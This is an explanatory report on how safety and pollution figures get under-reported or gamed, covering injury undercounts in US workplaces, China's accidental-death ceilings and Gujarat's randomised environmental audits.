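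In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) anonymously surveyed apprentice carpenters in Illinois and Missouri during their classroom training, and 1,020 (85%) took part. Fewer than half said that workers on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time, and over 30% said they rarely or never did. About 15% knew of colleagues who had used their private health insurance for a work injury. The most common explanation was that employers disliked or might lay off people who claimed workers' compensation.

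### Estimating what no record contains

Surveys depend on memory and opinion. Researchers can instead compare two official records and estimate how many injuries appear in neither, using capture–recapture, a method first developed for counting wildlife.

Suppose that employers' logs contain 400 injuries, compensation records contain 300, and 120 injuries appear in both. The logs include 120 of the 300 compensated injuries, or 40%. If they include the same share of all injuries, the total is 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000. The two sets of records contain 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different injuries, so an estimated 420 are missing from both.

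Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, matched individual cases from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey, which draws on employers' logs, to workers' compensation claims in six states from 1998 to 2001. They matched them by details such as the worker's name, the employer and the date of injury. They included only injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days, or more than seven in New Mexico, so minor cuts and bruises do not explain the results.

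| State | Share in compensation records | Share in employer survey | Share in employer survey if the records are strongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 52% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 71% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 45% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 53% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 37% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 53% |

Across the six states, the employer survey missed almost 340,000 injuries and the compensation systems missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 injuries were recorded in neither.

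These totals assume that being in one record makes an injury no more likely to be in the other. Boden and Ozonoff doubt this, because the same person may fill in both forms, and an injury that the worker hides from the supervisor will very rarely reach either. Such a link makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too low. The last column of the table assumes that the odds of an injury reaching the compensation system are five times as high if it is also in the survey. In the example with 400 and 300 cases, the same assumption would raise the number missing from both records from 420 to 2,100, and the total from 1,000 to 2,680. Researchers cannot tell from the two records alone how strong the link is.

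Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If misspelled names had made researchers miss 20 of the 120 matches, they would have estimated a total of 1,200 instead of 1,000. *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden's later sensitivity analysis for California, lists inaccurate matching among the method's main uncertainties, along with links between the records and differences in which workers they cover.

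The undercount is better established than its causes. Some employers wrongly assume that they don't need to log an injury that doesn't qualify for workers' compensation. Boden and Ozonoff cite evidence that laws making compensation claims harder reduce the survey's count of lost-time injuries by 10%. Other employers learn of an injury only after returning the survey. Fear of inspections may also contribute, but researchers cannot separate its effect from those of the other causes by matching records.

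If employers always missed the same share of injuries, the rate could still be a fair guide to whether work was getting safer. But reporting varies widely between states and can change over time. The House committee cites a study that found that changes to the record-keeping rules accounted for a significant part of an apparent fall in injuries. At the factory, a drop in reporting from 80% of injuries to 40% would halve the rate without making the work any safer.

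### Do incentives keep workers quiet?

A construction project for Intel in Oregon held a draw for a pickup truck, open only to workers who had not been injured. The truck stood outside the gates, where workers could see it every day. The winner told the crowd that he had broken his foot four months earlier and hidden the injury to stay in the draw, according to a safety consultant quoted in ENR's *The Prize Predicament*.

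The research gives much less clear support for blaming prizes. Lipscomb and colleagues compared how often the apprentices thought injuries were reported on sites with and without various practices. A ratio below 1 means less reporting on sites with the practice:

| Practice on the site | Ratio of reporting | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline for injured workers | 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.78 |
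| Rewards for individual workers | 1.23 | 1.04 to 1.46 |
| Rewards for crews | 1.26 | 1.03 to 1.53 |
| Rewards for supervisors | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.33 |
| Drug tests after an injury | 1.14 | 0.99 to 1.30 |

Where employers punished or threatened injured workers, 24% of apprentices said injuries were reported always or most of the time, compared with 48% where they did not. Rewards for workers were associated with slightly more reporting.

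Lipscomb and colleagues warned against taking this as proof that rewards do no harm. Apprentices were describing what they believed their colleagues did. Sites with rewards were also more likely to coach workers on safety, and well-run companies may both offer prizes and encourage reports. One apprentice thought that prizes made people try harder to be safe, while another described the attitude on some crews as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." Most of the written comments about reporting concerned the fear of losing a job rather than a prize.

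GAO searched research from 2001 to 2011 and found six studies of incentive programmes, only two of which examined injury reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on workers' perceptions. One, a survey of nurses, looked at rewards for low injury rates, while the other looked at rewards for safe behaviour. Researchers seldom have access to workers' medical records, so they cannot easily identify workers who don't report their injuries.

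Several of the experts GAO interviewed nevertheless believed that rewards for low rates discourage reporting, especially when an injury is easy to hide, the reward is large, or a whole team would lose it. Team rewards could matter a great deal, because if 20 people will each get $100 as long as nobody is hurt, one report costs the team $2,000.

Some insurers defend the programmes. A lawyer for Great American Insurance told an OSHA advisory committee that intentional under-reporting was not widespread in the United States. He said his company's clients had 59% fewer claims above $475,000 than actuaries expected, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *Insurers to OSHA*. Injuries this expensive are hard to hide, so the figure is some evidence that the clients had few catastrophic accidents. But it does not compare clients with and without incentive programmes, and it leaves out the smaller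 injuries that workers can most easily hide. A safety director at Johnson & Johnson replied that, in his experience, some programmes led to a spike in supposedly non-occupational injuries because workers went to their own doctors.

Other insurers are more cautious. A manager at Zurich told ENR that the company supported well-designed programmes that promote prevention, but had seen some programmes misused. MEM, a workers' compensation insurer, warns that employees do not want to be the one who "kept everybody from getting their Christmas bonus". According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, a senior OSHA official said in 2012 that the agency had asked employers for evidence that rewarding low injury rates improved safety and had received none.

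Newer research has not settled the question. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a 2022 conference paper, found fewer recorded injuries at companies that tied managers' pay to workplace safety. The association does not show whether the managers made work safer or their staff left more injuries unrecorded. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review from the same year, found only two studies of economic incentives in the category it examined.

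One of them, by Gregersen, included a bonus scheme for groups of drivers with much smaller penalties than the truck lottery. A group with 30 vehicles began with 6,000 Swedish kronor for a party or trip and lost 100 or 200 for each accident, depending on how serious it was. A single accident therefore cost the group at most about 3% of its money, whereas one reported injury on the Intel site ended a worker's chance of winning the truck. Drivers should be less tempted to hide an accident when reporting it costs so little.

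The evidence against punishing injured workers is therefore stronger than the evidence against prizes, though it comes mainly from one survey. Nobody has measured the effect of prizes well enough to tell whether they do serious harm or none.

### Mistaking luck for progress

Even with perfect reporting, the factory's rate would be a poor guide to how well its managers were doing. If the underlying risk stays at five injuries a year, the Poisson distribution implies that the factory will record two or fewer in about 12% of years. A company with 20 such factories should therefore expect that each year, by luck alone, two or three of them will record injury counts at least 60% below average. The company may then give those factories' managers bonuses and tell the other factories to copy them.

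Real improvement can be just as hard to see. If a manager halved the risk, to an average of 2.5 injuries a year, the factory would still record five or more in about 11% of years.

Hallowell and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single number. Five recordable injuries in a million hours give a rate of 1.0, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 2.34. They also compare two imaginary companies, one with seven injuries in 980,000 hours (a rate of 1.4) and the other with 24 injuries in six million hours (0.8). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, yet a client choosing a contractor would probably prefer the second company.

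Companies often publish these rates to two decimal places. But a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 people, to know that a rate of 1.0 really lies between 0.95 and 1.05. Hallowell and colleagues found that past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, which is over eight years and longer than most managers wait for a bonus.

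Under-reporting makes the injury rate noisier because it leaves fewer injuries to count. It is also a quicker way for managers to lower the rate than making the factory safer or waiting for the rate to fall by chance.

### Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. GAO notes that the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury and illness rates.

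The US Chemical Safety Board described the accident in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). While restarting a unit, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into an old vent system that was open to the air, and the vapour caught fire near trailers full of contractors.

A low injury rate is a poor measure of this kind of risk. Most of the injuries it counts come from falls, cuts and strained backs, which a company can reduce with better footwear and handrails, but those would not stop a tower from overflowing. A faulty alarm hurts nobody until someone needs it, so it adds nothing to the rate before then. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions.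 The panel also found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions, according to GAO. Honest injury reporting would not have corrected BP's mistake, and the fear of reprisals made it harder for managers to learn about hazards in any other way.

Counting the disasters themselves would not have helped much either. Suppose a refinery has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year, and cuts to maintenance raise it to 6%. The refinery still has a 73% chance of going five years without one.

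Many safety managers had assumed that small injuries and disasters share the same causes and occur in fixed proportions, so that reducing one would reduce the other. The idea goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety who also claimed in the 1930s that workers' unsafe acts caused 88% of accidents. Lipscomb and colleagues point out that he relied on reports by supervisors, who were quick to blame workers. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between recordable injuries and deaths in their records, which counts against the assumption. Deaths are so rare that a weak link might not have shown up, but a link too weak to detect would be of little use to a manager trying to prevent an explosion.

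### Severe injuries, near misses and checks on controls

One alternative is to count only severe injuries, which are harder to hide. American employers must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. An employer could still try to avoid an admission by pressing for outpatient treatment, or could move dangerous work to a contractor. The larger drawback is that severe injuries are rarer, so the count is even noisier at a single site. The count is more useful for a whole industry or a very large company.

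Deaths are the hardest injuries to conceal, particularly when someone other than the employer looks for them. Since 1992, federal statisticians have checked reports of workplace deaths against death certificates, compensation records, police reports and news stories. Before then, estimates of the national total ranged from 3,000 to 11,000 a year. Officials can still face pressure to undercount deaths when they have to stay below a limit, as they did in China.

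Comparing minor injuries with severe ones can also help reveal under-reporting. Lipscomb and colleagues describe a university building project in Colorado that rewarded workers and supervisors for low injury rates but penalised them for failing to report injuries. The project recorded quite high rates of minor injuries and very few serious ones, which suggests that people were reporting honestly and that the site was fairly safe. If a site records several serious injuries and hardly any minor ones, there is reason to suspect that minor injuries are going unreported.

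Another option is to reward workers for reporting near misses, events that could have hurt someone but did not. This reverses the usual incentive, because workers gain by speaking up. One apprentice in the carpenters' survey worked on a site with monthly prizes for reporting and correcting hazards. Workers can game this by reporting trivial hazards to win a prize or meet a quota, and managers can encourage it. A rise in reports could also mean either more danger or more openness. A better measure might be how many of the reported hazards the company fixes, if someone checks the repairs.

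A third approach is to inspect the protections. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, propose checks on hazards with enough energy to cause serious harm. An inspector might record whether each person working at height has a secure anchor and harness. The equivalent at a refinery would be to test whether a tower's alarms worked.

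These checks produce far more data than injuries do. If an inspector makes 200 independent checks and finds the protection in place in 180, the result is 90% with a margin of error of about four percentage points. A site could do this in weeks, whereas a year of injuries left the factory's true rate uncertain by a factor of five. But the percentage covers only the protections on the inspector's list. Managers could also choose easy jobs to inspect or warn crews in advance, so that, as with the diesel cars, results would be better in the test than in normal use. Choosing the jobs and times at random would make this harder. The method would also need evidence that sites with better scores go on to have fewer deaths and serious injuries.

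### American rules on incentives

American law prohibits employers from retaliating against workers who report injuries. A rule that took effect at the end of 2016 also prohibits employers from discouraging reports, partly because OSHA was concerned that incentive programmes could make records incomplete, according to SHRM.

OSHA has not banned rewards for low injury rates. A later memo allows employers to withhold a prize after a reported injury if they have taken "adequate precautions" to make sure workers feel free to report, according to Safety+Health's *Safety incentive programs*. In 2021 the agency was reviewing this guidance and had postponed work on a formal rule about incentives and post-accident drug tests.

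GAO reported in 2012 that one of OSHA's own programmes exempted employers from routine inspections if they had exemplary safety systems and relatively low injury rates. The programme did not allow these employers to reward their workers for low rates, but the exemption gave the employers themselves a similar incentive.

Enforcement is also laborious. To prove that an employer has left injuries out of its log, inspectors have to interview workers, obtain their medical records and compare both with the log. If a worker has told no one about an injury, not even a doctor, only the interview can reveal it.

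## Setting thresholds and rewards: China's limits on accidental deaths

In 2004 the Chinese government began giving each province a yearly limit on accidental deaths, known as a "death ceiling". Until then, provincial officials had won promotion mainly through economic growth, and Chinese workers were more than ten times as likely to die at work as workers in the United States or England. The government wanted to cut deaths by about 10% a year and divided that goal among the provinces.

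Each province had a ceiling for all accidental deaths and separate ceilings for categories including coal mining, fires, railways and roads. Exceeding a ceiling could block an official's promotion. In the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), the economist Raymond Fisman gave the example of a provincial leader with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths. Reaching 1,300 would do the leader no harm, but one more death would probably end any hope of getting ahead.

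According to official figures, provinces generally met their ceilings on accidental deaths, and recorded deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. Deaths are harder to hide than cuts or sprains, so one might expect this target to hold up better than an injury rate.

### The break at the ceiling

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling for 2005 to 2012. A ratio of 1 means a province exactly met its ceiling. For all accidental deaths together, the average ratio was 0.94.

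A province's total depends partly on luck, so roughly as many provinces should finish slightly above the ceiling as slightly below it. If many more finish just below, the reports are bunching. The table shows how this might look in 114 hypothetical reports. The middle column gives values from a smooth curve estimated from reports well away from the ceiling.

| Reported deaths as a share of the ceiling | Reports expected | Reports observed |
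|---|---|---|
| 92–94% | 12 | 12 |
| 94–96% | 16 | 16 |
| 96–98% | 19 | 20 |
| 98–100% | 20 | 40 |
| Just over 100–102% | 19 | 4 |
| 102–104% | 16 | 10 |
| 104–106% | 12 | 12 |

There are 21 more reports than expected below the ceiling and 21 fewer above it, which suggests that about 21 provinces somehow got their totals under the ceiling. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) used a similar method in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* to estimate how much pollution readings near an official cutoff were manipulated.

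Fisman and Wang used the economist Justin McCrary's test, which doesn't need an expected column. It fits one curve to the reports below the ceiling and another to those above, then checks whether they meet at the ceiling. For all accidental deaths combined, the curves were far apart, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Every separate category also had a statistically significant gap.

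Two further patterns point to manipulation. The break was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are probably the hardest to hide or reclassify. Most of the adjustment also happened in the last three months of the year, since at the end of September only coal mining had a clear break at 75% of the ceiling.

Fisman told the American Economic Association that he and Wang were claiming only that officials found some way to "fudge the numbers", not that deaths went unreported. An official could, for example, put a death in a category that did not count toward the limit. According to *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022), official statistics often left out subcontracted miners, and some mining accidents were recorded as natural disasters.

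Officials could also take advantage of how road deaths are counted. Chinese police count a death only if it happens within seven days of the crash, whereas most countries allow 30 days (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2016, *Examining Road Traffic Mortality Status in China*). An official near the ceiling would therefore benefit if an injured driver died on the eighth day instead of the seventh. Fisman and Wang had quarterly and yearly totals, which cannot show whether anyone delayed a death or changed its recorded date.

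### What bunching cannot show

Bunching of reported death totals just below the ceiling shows that people responded to it, but not how. A governor who learns in November that the province is close to its ceiling could falsify records, or could send inspectors to the worst mines or shut them until January. Inspections or closures would save lives, at least until the mines reopened, but would produce the same bunching and the same timing as falsified records.

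The small break for large accidents is some evidence for false reports, since closing a dangerous mine should prevent large accidents as well as small ones. But large accidents are rare and unpredictable, so a last-minute safety campaign might not have much effect on them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need an independent count of deaths or a record of what officials did in those months. If the number of accidental deaths on a province's death certificates fell along with its reported deaths in the last quarter, the safety effort was probably real.

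Bunching is also of little use for judging provinces far from the limit. If every province left out a tenth of its deaths, the whole distribution would shift down without a break. A sharp break is therefore good evidence that a metric has a problem, but the figures can be manipulated without producing one.

### How much of the fall was real

Some of Fisman and Wang's results can be read more hopefully. During the study period, 15 provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules that extended the incentive to city officials. Fisman and Wang report larger declines in deaths where these rules applied, but the evidence is fairly weak. Without the rules, the chance of exceeding a ceiling was 19%. The rules were associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points, which was significant only at the 10% level. They were also associated with fewer deaths as a share of the ceiling, but those estimates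 were not significant even at that level. Provinces with and without the rules differed mainly around the ceiling, where false reports would also produce a difference.

An earlier paper also hints at a real effect. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that workers at politically connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting safety targets. Perhaps the targets gave regulators a reason to stand up to connected companies, though those companies may also have become better at hiding deaths.

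*Where Are the Missing Dead?* (Liu, 2023) examines records of 13,350 individual fatal accidents between July 2000 and the end of 2005. After the ceilings took effect, reported deaths fell by 33.8% relative to a control group of provinces, and reported accidents fell by 29.4%. The whole decline came from sectors that rival officials could not easily observe. Outside road traffic, deaths fell by about 42%, while the estimate for road deaths was too uncertain to show a change. Liu concludes that officials competing for promotion deter one another from misreporting accidents that their rivals can see, but misreport the rest.

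Real improvement could have produced a similar pattern. Most accidents outside road traffic were in mines, and a government can close a dangerous mine much more easily than it can change how millions of people drive. Yang and colleagues note that fatality rates were reportedly almost ten times higher in small local mines than in large state-owned mines, and that the government had been closing small mines since the late 1990s. If the provinces in Liu's treated group closed more small mines, deaths would have fallen most in the same sectors.

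The 33.8% figure also cannot be applied to the national total, because mining accounts for about two-thirds of the accidents in Liu's records and road traffic for a fifth, whereas roughly three-quarters of the deaths in Fisman and Wang's data happened on the roads. Liu also reports mixed results from monthly data. The estimated overall effect on deaths in that data was close to zero, possibly because many months had no records.

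The national trend therefore depends heavily on road deaths, for which the police and the health department report different figures. Police figures peaked in 2002 and then fell steadily, while the health department's, which are based on death certificates from about a tenth of the population, did not peak until 2012. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which the police count was about half the health count. The seven-day rule explains little of this gap, because the standard correction for it adds only 8%.

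To judge which source was more plausible, Huang and colleagues fitted a curve relating road deaths to vehicles per person. Deaths usually rise as a country acquires cars and fall later as its roads become safer. According to the police figures, deaths in China peaked at 0.06 vehicles per person, less than half the lowest level at which they peaked in any of 13 other countries. According to the health figures, the peak came at 0.17, well within the normal range. This comparison suggests that the health figures are more plausible, although China could be an exception. The death ceilings cannot be the only cause of the discrepancy, because the police figures began falling two years before the programme started.

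The official figures for coal mining are much more encouraging, with deaths per million tons of coal falling from 3.85 in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019, but Yang and colleagues doubt this apparent success. They collected 180 cases of concealed mining accidents and found that cover-ups continued after the government introduced its targets, at large legal mines as well as small ones. After an explosion killed 34 miners and a rescuer in 2008, officials at the mine helped move the bodies and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan, which kept the disaster secret for 85 days.

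The cases prove that concealment continued, but they cannot show what share of deaths went unrecorded. Even if mines reported every death in 2001 and hid nine out of ten in 2019, the true death rate would still have fallen by 79%. *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright, 2021) concludes that the figures almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement, and gives state policy a central role in it, along with economic development and changes in the labour market. The government therefore probably saved many miners' lives, though this does not show how many of them the ceilings saved.

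### A fixed line or a gradual reward

Instead of setting a ceiling, the government could have given officials a small reward for every death avoided. An invented example shows how the two designs affect the motive to cheat. Suppose that staying within a ceiling of 100 deaths earns an official 100 career points, while the gradual reward gives 4 points for each fewer death on the record. Under either system, an official who hides *n* deaths loses *n*² points through trouble and risk, so each death is harder to hide than the last.

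| Real deaths | Hidden with a ceiling | Reported with a ceiling | Hidden with a gradual reward | Reported with a gradual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| 101 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 99 |
| 109 | 9 | 100 | 2 | 107 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 | 2 | 118 |

With a ceiling, an official with 109 deaths hides nine, because he loses 81 points by hiding them and would lose 100 by reporting them. An official with 120 deaths reports honestly, because he would lose 400 points by hiding 20 and loses only 100 by reporting them. With the gradual reward, every official hides two deaths, since hiding a third would lose him another 5 points and gain him only 4.

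The incentive to actually prevent deaths follows the same pattern. The official with 90 deaths gains nothing by preventing one more. The official with 120 gains nothing by preventing ten or fewer, but after preventing 11 could gain by hiding the other nine. Under the gradual reward, each official gains 4 points for every death prevented.

Audits also work better with a gradual reward. If they added an expected penalty of 4 points for each hidden death, nobody would hide any under the gradual system. With a ceiling, an official with 108 deaths would still hide eight, even though the drawbacks of hiding them would add up to 96 points. A ceiling does make cheating easier to detect. Without audits, every official under the gradual system would underreport by two deaths, leaving no break for McCrary's test to find.

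Ceilings are especially harsh when the numbers are small. Farm accidents killed an average of 13 people per province each year. If a province has an underlying average of 13 deaths and a ceiling of 13, the Poisson distribution implies that it will exceed the ceiling by chance in about 43% of years. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have to lower its average to about 8.5. An official who has made farms safer may still have 14 deaths in December and a career that depends on hiding one of them.

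Fisman and Wang found that the government's next ceiling for a province closely followed the deaths the province had just reported. A province that reported 10% fewer deaths could expect its next ceiling to be about 5% lower. This gives officials a reason not to report too large an improvement, and they might even invent deaths to keep the ceiling high.

Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials avoided large declines in deaths. Such declines were about as common after 2004 as before. The test covered only deaths in industry, trade and non-coal mining, because no other category had figures from before the programme.

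Ranking officials against one another would remove the fixed limit, but it would make each official's incentives depend on the others' numbers. Shi and Xi, in *Race to Safety*, found that coal mine deaths in Chinese cities rose and fell with those in other cities whose officials were political rivals. They found no such link between cities in different provinces. Officials may have worked on safety only hard enough to keep up with their rivals, or reported deaths only as honestly as their rivals did.

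### When gaming is an acceptable cost

A reward that people game can still do more good than harm. In *Non-linear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits*, Freeman, Huang and Li (2021) studied a large Chinese insurance company that paid new sales agents a bonus when their monthly commission passed certain thresholds. In January 2015 the company raised both the thresholds and the bonuses. After that, an agent in the first three months who earned 499 yuan in life insurance commission got no bonus, while one who earned 500 yuan got a bonus of 600 yuan.

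The agents gamed the new thresholds. Their commissions bunched just above them, they neglected other kinds of insurance, and they signed up more customers who later withdrew or whom the company rejected as unhealthy. For every 100 yuan of additional life insurance commission, cancelled contracts took away 27 yuan, and lower sales of other products cost about 11 more.

That still left a gain of about 62 yuan. Even after cancellations, life insurance commissions rose by 38.5% to 53.7%, depending on how long the agents had worked there, while those of longer-serving agents outside the scheme hardly changed. Freeman and colleagues estimate that the company kept 63% of the total gain. New agents also became less likely to leave, which suggests that the extra pay outweighed any extra strain.

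The study does not show that thresholds work better than gradual rewards. Most of the agents already had threshold bonuses, which the reform made larger. Agents in their tenth to twelfth months had previously earned only ordinary commission, a gradual reward, and their sales rose the most. But the bonuses also raised their total pay, so the improvement may have come from the extra money rather than the thresholds.

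There is more reason for caution about safety. The insurer could check what it was paying for, because a department screened new customers and agents normally received their pay only after the company had dealt with cancellations. It could therefore subtract the cost of gaming from the gain and see that the gain was larger. Fisman and Wang could not do this for the death ceilings because they had no reliable count of actual deaths, and they say it is hard to tell whether the programme made anyone safer.

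When an agent sold a policy to the wrong customer, the company that had designed the bonus bore much of the loss, but when an official hides a death, the harm may fall on future workers. A Chinese mine must stop work after an accident and wait for an investigation, so concealing the accident can leave the same hazard in place for the next shift. Huang and colleagues suggest that the low police figures may have contributed to China's failure to strengthen its road safety laws.

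Some gaming of a safety target may still be acceptable. A province that prevents 50 deaths and hides ten is safer than one that prevents none and reports honestly. But a government can know whether the target is preventing deaths or only hiding them only if it has a second count that the officials under pressure do not control, and it may not want one. Fisman and Wang point out that if China's leaders mainly wanted to limit public discontent, falling numbers may have been acceptable to them whether or not they were true.

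## Choosing who measures and who pays them

Even when a government wants an independent count of deaths or pollution, the person who supplies it may have a reason to report good news. In many industries the inspected company chooses the inspector, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same inspector next year. An inspector may lose the client by reporting problems and attract others by being known as lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no auditing market that worked differently, other than the one they had just created in an experiment in India.

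### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Under the safeguards in the original rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could be barred from the work.

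But the plants hired and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a new system for 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

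1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. These back-checks were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

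The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent back-checkers to some of those plants too, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results for particulates, the fine dust in smoke.

| Particulate readings | Reported by auditors | Found by back-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% |
| Old system: above the limit | 7% | 59% |
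| New system: 75–100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

The back-checkers' readings were widely spread. If plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, those readings would have bunched below the limit as the auditors' did. The back-checkers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who makes up a number has no need to find out that a plant is doing well, and a figure slightly below the limit is unlikely to attract attention.

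Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Plants knew when an auditor was coming and could have run their equipment more carefully that day, which might explain some of the gap between audits and back-checks. But plants in both groups had this warning, so the warning does not explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new system.

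The new system changed how the same firms reported, rather than attracting more honest auditors. Among firms that audited plants under both systems in the same year, a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at one that had hired it.

### Why the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system. J-PAL, a research network that several of the study's authors belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard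 deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine because the same plants had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found the plant at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found it above ten times the limit. More accurate measurement therefore seems to have reduced pollution mainly where a bad reading had serious consequences.

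The researchers tested the four parts only together, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still make up the readings. Without random assignment, plants would keep looking for lenient auditors. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, they couldn't afford to do the work.

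There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system when a back-checker had recently visited one of their clients.

A 20% chance of a back-check is a stronger deterrent than it may sound. If each plant's chance is independent, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 89% chance of having at least one of them back-checked. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the whole system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warned that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

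### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but they also needed permission from the court that had created the audit system, and they didn't get it until 2015. The regulator then began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, and it set their fees in advance. It was still assigning them this way in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

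The regulator did not adopt the back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves and had not hired anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had taken up the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar systems but continued to let companies certify their own compliance.

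India's national auditor, the CAG, later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, mostly on large industrial sites such as power stations and refineries. CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' data and those from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. It does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they do not prove that auditors were again understating the plants' pollution. The CAG also complained that the public could not see the reports and that most of them omitted total emissions. It concluded that these omissions had defeated the scheme's purpose.

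Nobody has measured how well random assignment and fixed fees work without back-checks. A plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but it can still offer its assigned auditor a bribe. An auditor who skips the measurements also has less reason to fear being caught. The success of the 2009–2010 experiment is therefore not good evidence for the system Gujarat runs today.

### Automated monitors in China

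Another way to deal with an unreliable measurer is to replace the person with a machine. In the early 2010s, China's central government suspected local officials of tampering with air pollution data and began to automate the monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after the change at 654 monitoring stations. Reported levels of PM10, particles less than ten micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

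The simplest explanation for the rise is that the old figures were too low. Real safety almost certainly did not get worse, since automating a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier. New factories or a cold winter could raise pollution, but probably not suddenly on the day of the change, and the 123 cities in the study did not all automate on the same day. A run of bad weather might explain a temporary rise, but this one lasted.

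The increase might partly reflect a technical difference between the old and new instruments, but if that were the only cause, we would expect broadly similar changes everywhere. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that the estimated change was positive in over 70% of the cities, and statistically significant in 33 of those. An earlier version of the study, by Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those where the air was actually dirtier. This pattern fits tampering better than a difference in equipment, because officials in dirty cities had more to hide.

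The false figures also left people less able to protect themselves. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, and such searches strongly predict purchases. People had presumably been buying too little protection because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

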